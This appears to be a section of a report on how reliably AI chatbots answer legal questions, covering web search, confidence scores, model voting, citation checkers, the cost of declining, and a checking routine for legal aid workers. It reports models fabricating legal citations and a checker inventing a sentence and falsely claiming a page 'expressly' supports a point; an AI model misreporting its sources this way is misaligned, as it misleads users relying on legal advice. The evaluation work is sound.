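| ChatGPT-5.1, recent amendment | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, recent amendment | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
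| ChatGPT-5.2, older version applies | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older version applies | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older version applies | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Web search helped the two Claude models a great deal and the others little or not at all. The number of correct conclusions overstates how much it helped, because many questions had yes-or-no answers that a model could guess. On recent amendments, ChatGPT-5.1 got full marks for applying the right version of the law in 14% of answers when working closed-book, 17% with web search and about 74% with the dated collection.

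Web search also did worse on older events. Its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.20 to 0.24 lower for events before late October 2014 than for later ones. The other methods showed no significant difference. A likely reason is that search engines favour current pages, which usually show only the current law.

The test favoured the dated collection, since the team had drawn the questions from statutes in it. It may have put closed-book answers at a disadvantage, because the prompt told models to rely only on legal texts supplied to them and to decline if the information was insufficient. The models are also at least about a year old. Germany has abundant legal text online, so web search could do worse in a country where the official text is a scan or the main legal database blocks automated access. It may then return a larger neighbour's law instead. In the study by Ceron and colleagues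 described earlier, answers to English questions took an American perspective slightly more often with web search than without it.

No published 2026 test appears to compare fabrication rates between large and small jurisdictions with web search switched on. A tester could ask matched questions about a large and a small country without sources, with web search, and with the correct provisions pasted into the prompt. Suppose the fabrication rates were 10%, 5% and 4% for the large country and 40%, 30% and 8% for the small one. Web search would narrow the gap from 30 points to 25, but the small country's rate would go from four times the large country's to six times. Pasting in the provisions would cut the gap to 4 points, so most of the gap left after web search would come from failing to find or use the right text online. Saving the search results would show whether they included the official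 text. If they did not, the country could gain more from publishing its laws in a form that search tools can read than from waiting for a better model.

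## Checking citations and declining to answer

Even with the right legal text in the prompt, a model can cite the wrong article or misstate the right one. So someone has to catch false answers before a user relies on them, or the model has to withhold them. The easiest warning signs to get would come from the model itself.

### Confidence and repetition

In the test on Saudi and European data protection law, the models gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 1. Alrajeh found that 91% of the fabricated citations had a score of 0.8 or more. The average score was 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct answers. A chatbot that hid every answer scoring below 0.8 would have stopped only about eight of the 90 fabrications. A higher threshold would stop more of them but would also discard most of the correct answers.

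Asking a model the same question repeatedly looks more promising. In the three-city test, Curran and colleagues also counted how many of a model's ten responses to a question matched the most common one word for word. Across the three models, the rank correlation between this count and the error rate was −0.89, where −1 would mean that the error rate fell with every increase in agreement.

That correlation was almost certainly calculated across groups of answers, not single ones. For GPT-4o, it was −0.60 and significant only at the 10% level. A correlation that strong across 300 separate answers would almost never arise by chance. Across ten groups, one for each possible number of matching responses, it would arise about 7% of the time, which fits the reported result.

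A strong correlation between groups can coexist with poor sorting of single answers, as these invented figures show.

| Matching responses out of ten | Answers | Answers with errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 4 to 7 | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| 8 to 10 | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The correlation between the groups is a perfect −1. But if a legal aid body used only the answers in the bottom row, 40% of them would still contain errors, and it would discard 75 of the 135 accurate answers. Curran and colleagues planned to publish their marks for each answer, which would let anyone count the errors among answers that matched ten times out of ten.

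Word-for-word matching also treats a rephrased answer as a disagreement. Comparing only the cited section and any deadline or amount might work better. Neither method can catch an error that the model repeats every time, such as a time limit that has since been amended.

### Asking several models

On Manrique and colleagues' Colombian multiple-choice questions, a majority vote among all 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The reason to try a vote is that different models might make different mistakes, which the majority would cancel out.

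The models were right about 75% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority of 15 such models would have been right about 98% of the time. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user would have had no way of knowing which model to believe.

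The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models, so it could help an organisation that doesn't know which model is best for its country's law. But a test with a few hundred multiple-choice questions could identify a model that does better than the vote.

### A real article can be the wrong one

Software can check whether an authority exists far more easily than whether it supports the claim. But in the Colombian test, only 1.6% of the numbered citations were invented, while 45.2% were to real but wrong authorities. An existence check would therefore catch only about 3% of the bad citations, and the share of bad citations would fall from 47% before the check to 46% among those that passed.

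In the three-city test, checking that each cited law existed would have caught only about 1% of the faulty answers. Checking that each cited section existed would have caught more. It is still worth checking that cited court cases exist, since citing an invented case in a court filing can lead to a sanction.

Alrajeh proposes a "lightweight guardrail" that would look up every cited article number in the official text before the user sees the answer. Alrajeh says this would turn nearly all the fabrications in the study into visible warnings at negligible cost, because the study's scoring software did the same check. But that software also had an answer key showing which article governed each question, which a chatbot answering a new question would not have.

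Without the key, the check could reject only the repealed Article 32 and article numbers above 43, the last in the Saudi law. Most of the fabricated citations would pass, because the models usually gave article numbers that exist in the law.

A somewhat stronger check would show the user what the cited article is about. Alrajeh's list of the subject of every article in the Saudi law, in Arabic and English, would make this easy. A user who asked about deleting personal data and saw that the cited article covered something else would know that something was wrong. The check would expose many of the citations to the two articles that models used for unrelated subjects. It would work less well for the 40% of wrong citations that were within three articles of the right one, since neighbouring articles often deal with related matters. It would also miss the error of citing a real article on data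 breaches for the 72-hour deadline, which is only in the regulations, because someone has to read the article to see that the deadline isn't there.

### How well do automatic checkers read?

Citations from newer models still need checking. In the drafting test by Liu and colleagues, the share of false case citations fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the mid-2024 releases of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). The newest model they tested dates from late 2025, so the results don't cover later models.

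The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, while half of those cited by one GPT-4o release had more than about 105. Obscure cases are harder to check. If a model makes half as many errors per citation but cites twice as many cases, the reader has as many false citations to find as before.

To test whether AI can do this checking, Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from American appeal briefs written before 2022 and added earlier models' misstatements of cases. The AI checkers could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. The table shows the share of each kind of error that three of the checkers found, and the last row shows how often their objections were right.

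| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 4% | 19% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% | 79% |
| Misstated content | 83% | 66% | 60% |
| Objections that were right | 41% | 76% | 17% |

The checkers were good at finding invented cases but much worse at finding wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the page numbers that lawyers cite. About 20% of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. GPT-5 found the most errors, but about six in ten of its objections were false alarms. It also took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, even though half of the excerpts contained at most two case citations. Checking a whole brief this way could be slow and expensive.

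In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models the text of the cited page so that they didn't have to search for it. The citations came from American court opinions and briefs. Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one in some citations and changed only the page number in others. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs.

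In one example, the page cited for a quotation about reading statements in context was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and invented a sentence from the page to support it. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, it falsely claimed that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" supported the point. A checker's explanation is therefore no evidence that it read the text correctly. When the missed errors involved a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search would have caught most of them.

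Stricter instructions helped the models catch more wrong citations, but also made them reject more valid ones. GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught 60% of the wrong pages in court opinions and rejected 13% of the valid citations. When Verma told it to check quotations and not to accept a page just because it was on the same topic, it caught 73% and rejected 20%. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels for only 84% to 88% of a small sample, so some of the apparent misses may have been acceptable citations.

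The value of such a checker depends on how many citations are wrong to begin with. The next table applies GPT-5.4's original rates to 1,000 citations in two places, using hypothetical shares of wrong citations.

| | Well-documented law | Thinly covered law |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 50 | 450 |
| Wrong citations caught | 30 | 269 |
| Valid citations rejected | 124 | 72 |
| Objections that are right | 19% | 79% |
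| Accepted citations that are wrong | 2% | 27% |

For well-documented law, four in five objections to citations are false alarms, but nearly all the citations that pass are sound. For thinly covered law, most objections are right, but more than a quarter of the citations that pass are still wrong. People working with thinly covered law therefore have good reason to act on an objection, but little reason to rely on a citation because it passed.

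*When Citations Mislead?* reports higher scores on a related task. Seven models read recent decisions of New York's highest court and judged whether each of 3,396 short claims about them was supported, contradicted or absent from the text. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, though it had helped prepare the test. Together, the models accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims and 15.4% of the absent ones.

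Some of these errors arose because the models relied on their own legal knowledge. Many accepted a true claim that a case involved leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt, although the decision didn't say this and only cited the section of the traffic law that covers the offence. This mistake could be more harmful with a small country's law, because a model might accept a claim that is true only of a larger neighbour's law.

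The study suggests using several checkers, because most errors were specific to one or a few models. A majority vote would probably not help much, since the seven models' majority verdict was wrong on 4.7% of the claims, while the best model alone was wrong on about 3%. Sending a claim to a person whenever any checker rejects it would catch more unsupported claims, because there were only eight claims that all seven models misjudged. It would also raise more false alarms. Each model rejected about 2% of the supported claims on average, so seven models together could reject up to about 15%.

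### Do checkers work outside the United States?

These three benchmarks cover only American case law, not statutes. The closest evidence from elsewhere is the 91% agreement on bad citations between the AI judge and the human legal team in the Colombian study. But Colombia is a large country, and the AI judge relied on its own knowledge, which would be a weaker basis for checking the law of Malta or Jersey.

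Parts of the task could be easier in countries whose law is mainly in codes. The official text of a code includes its article numbers, so the missing page numbers that hampered the American checkers would not be a problem. An article is also usually much shorter than a judgment, so there is less text to search for support.

Gaps in legal databases would make citations harder to check. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. If a small country's online collection lacked 30% of its regulations, a checker that treated every missing text as invented would reject 30% of the correct citations to the country's regulations. A checker should report "not found" as a separate result.

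Canada's more complete public database, CanLII, makes citations easier to check. It has nearly all court decisions since 2001, and an Ontario tribunal remarked in 2025 that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American litigants have no single free equivalent. But CanLII bans automated access, so a person can check citations there more easily than software can.

### What caution costs

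A model can also give fewer false answers by declining more questions. The most recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a general knowledge test launched in October 2026. It includes law as one of six subject areas, but its overall scores are weak evidence of how models perform on any one country's law.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. This is a large improvement on November 2025, when Jackson and colleagues introduced the test and all but three models were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly.

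Fable 5.2 still tends to guess. Out of every 100 questions, it failed to answer 21 correctly, and on about 12 of those (57%) it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. A hypothetical model with that rate that answered 60% of the questions correctly would answer fewer than 2% wrongly and decline about 38%. Compared with Fable 5.2, it would give users 19 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and about ten fewer wrong ones. It would be the better choice if a wrong answer did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a correct answer did good.

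The net score treats that harm and that good as equal. An organisation that answers questions about appeal deadlines should subtract more than one point for each wrong answer when it compares models.

Caution can also deprive people of more correct answers in places with thinly covered law. In the invented example below, a bold model answers every question about the law of a large country and a small one. A cautious version declines when the law seems unfamiliar, which removes 90% of the false answers in both countries. It also removes 5% of the correct answers in the large country and half of those in the small one, because even the rules it has learned for the small country seem unfamiliar.

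| Country and model | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large country, bold model | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Large country, cautious model | 76 | 2 | 22 |
| Small country, bold model | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Small country, cautious model | 20 | 6 | 74 |

Making the model more cautious shrinks the gap in fabrication rates between the two countries from 40 percentage points to four, but it widens the gap in correct answers from 40 points to 56. In the small country, the cautious model helps only half as many people as the less cautious one. Reporting only the fabrication rates would therefore wrongly suggest that the cautious model serves both countries almost equally well.

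That may still be a good trade-off. For every 100 questions in the small country, 20 people lose a correct answer and 54 avoid a false one. Caution therefore does more good than harm if a false answer does more than about 40% as much harm as a correct answer does good. But real models may not be cautious in the right places. In the Saudi study, they recognised far fewer of the trap questions about the less familiar law.

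How much a user loses when a chatbot declines to answer also depends on what it offers instead. A chatbot that cannot confirm a time limit can warn that one probably applies and may be short, name the court or tribunal office that can confirm it, and help the user write to that office.

### A routine for a legal aid worker

The following routine needs only the official texts, a search function and some of a local lawyer's time.

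1. List every statement in the answer that could change what the client does, such as a deadline, an amount, a form or the name of a tribunal. Write the cited authority beside each one. Include statements with no citation, because they can be false too.

2. Find each authority in an official source. If it isn't online, ask the court registry or look in the printed gazette before deciding that the model invented it.

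3. Read the whole article, the articles on either side and any regulations made under it. Look for exceptions and for conditions that the client may not meet. Search the text for any words that the answer quotes.

4. Check that the rule applies in the client's part of the country and was in force on the relevant date. If the answer mentions an agency or court that doesn't exist locally, it may describe another country's law.

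5. If there is time, paste the article into a different model and ask it to copy out the exact words that support the statement. Search for those words in the official text. If the model objects, read the article again, but don't treat its approval as proof.

6. Send the answer to a local lawyer if a mistake could cost the client a home, a right to stay in the country or the chance to bring a claim. Do the same if an authority is still missing or the answer depends on court decisions. Until the lawyer confirms a deadline, tell the client to act by the earliest date that could apply.

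7. Ask the lawyer to review a random sample of the other answers as well, without knowing what the earlier checks found. If the lawyer finds no errors in 60 of them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. If errors do turn up, record which step should have caught them, and stop using the chatbot for that kind of question until the routine catches them.
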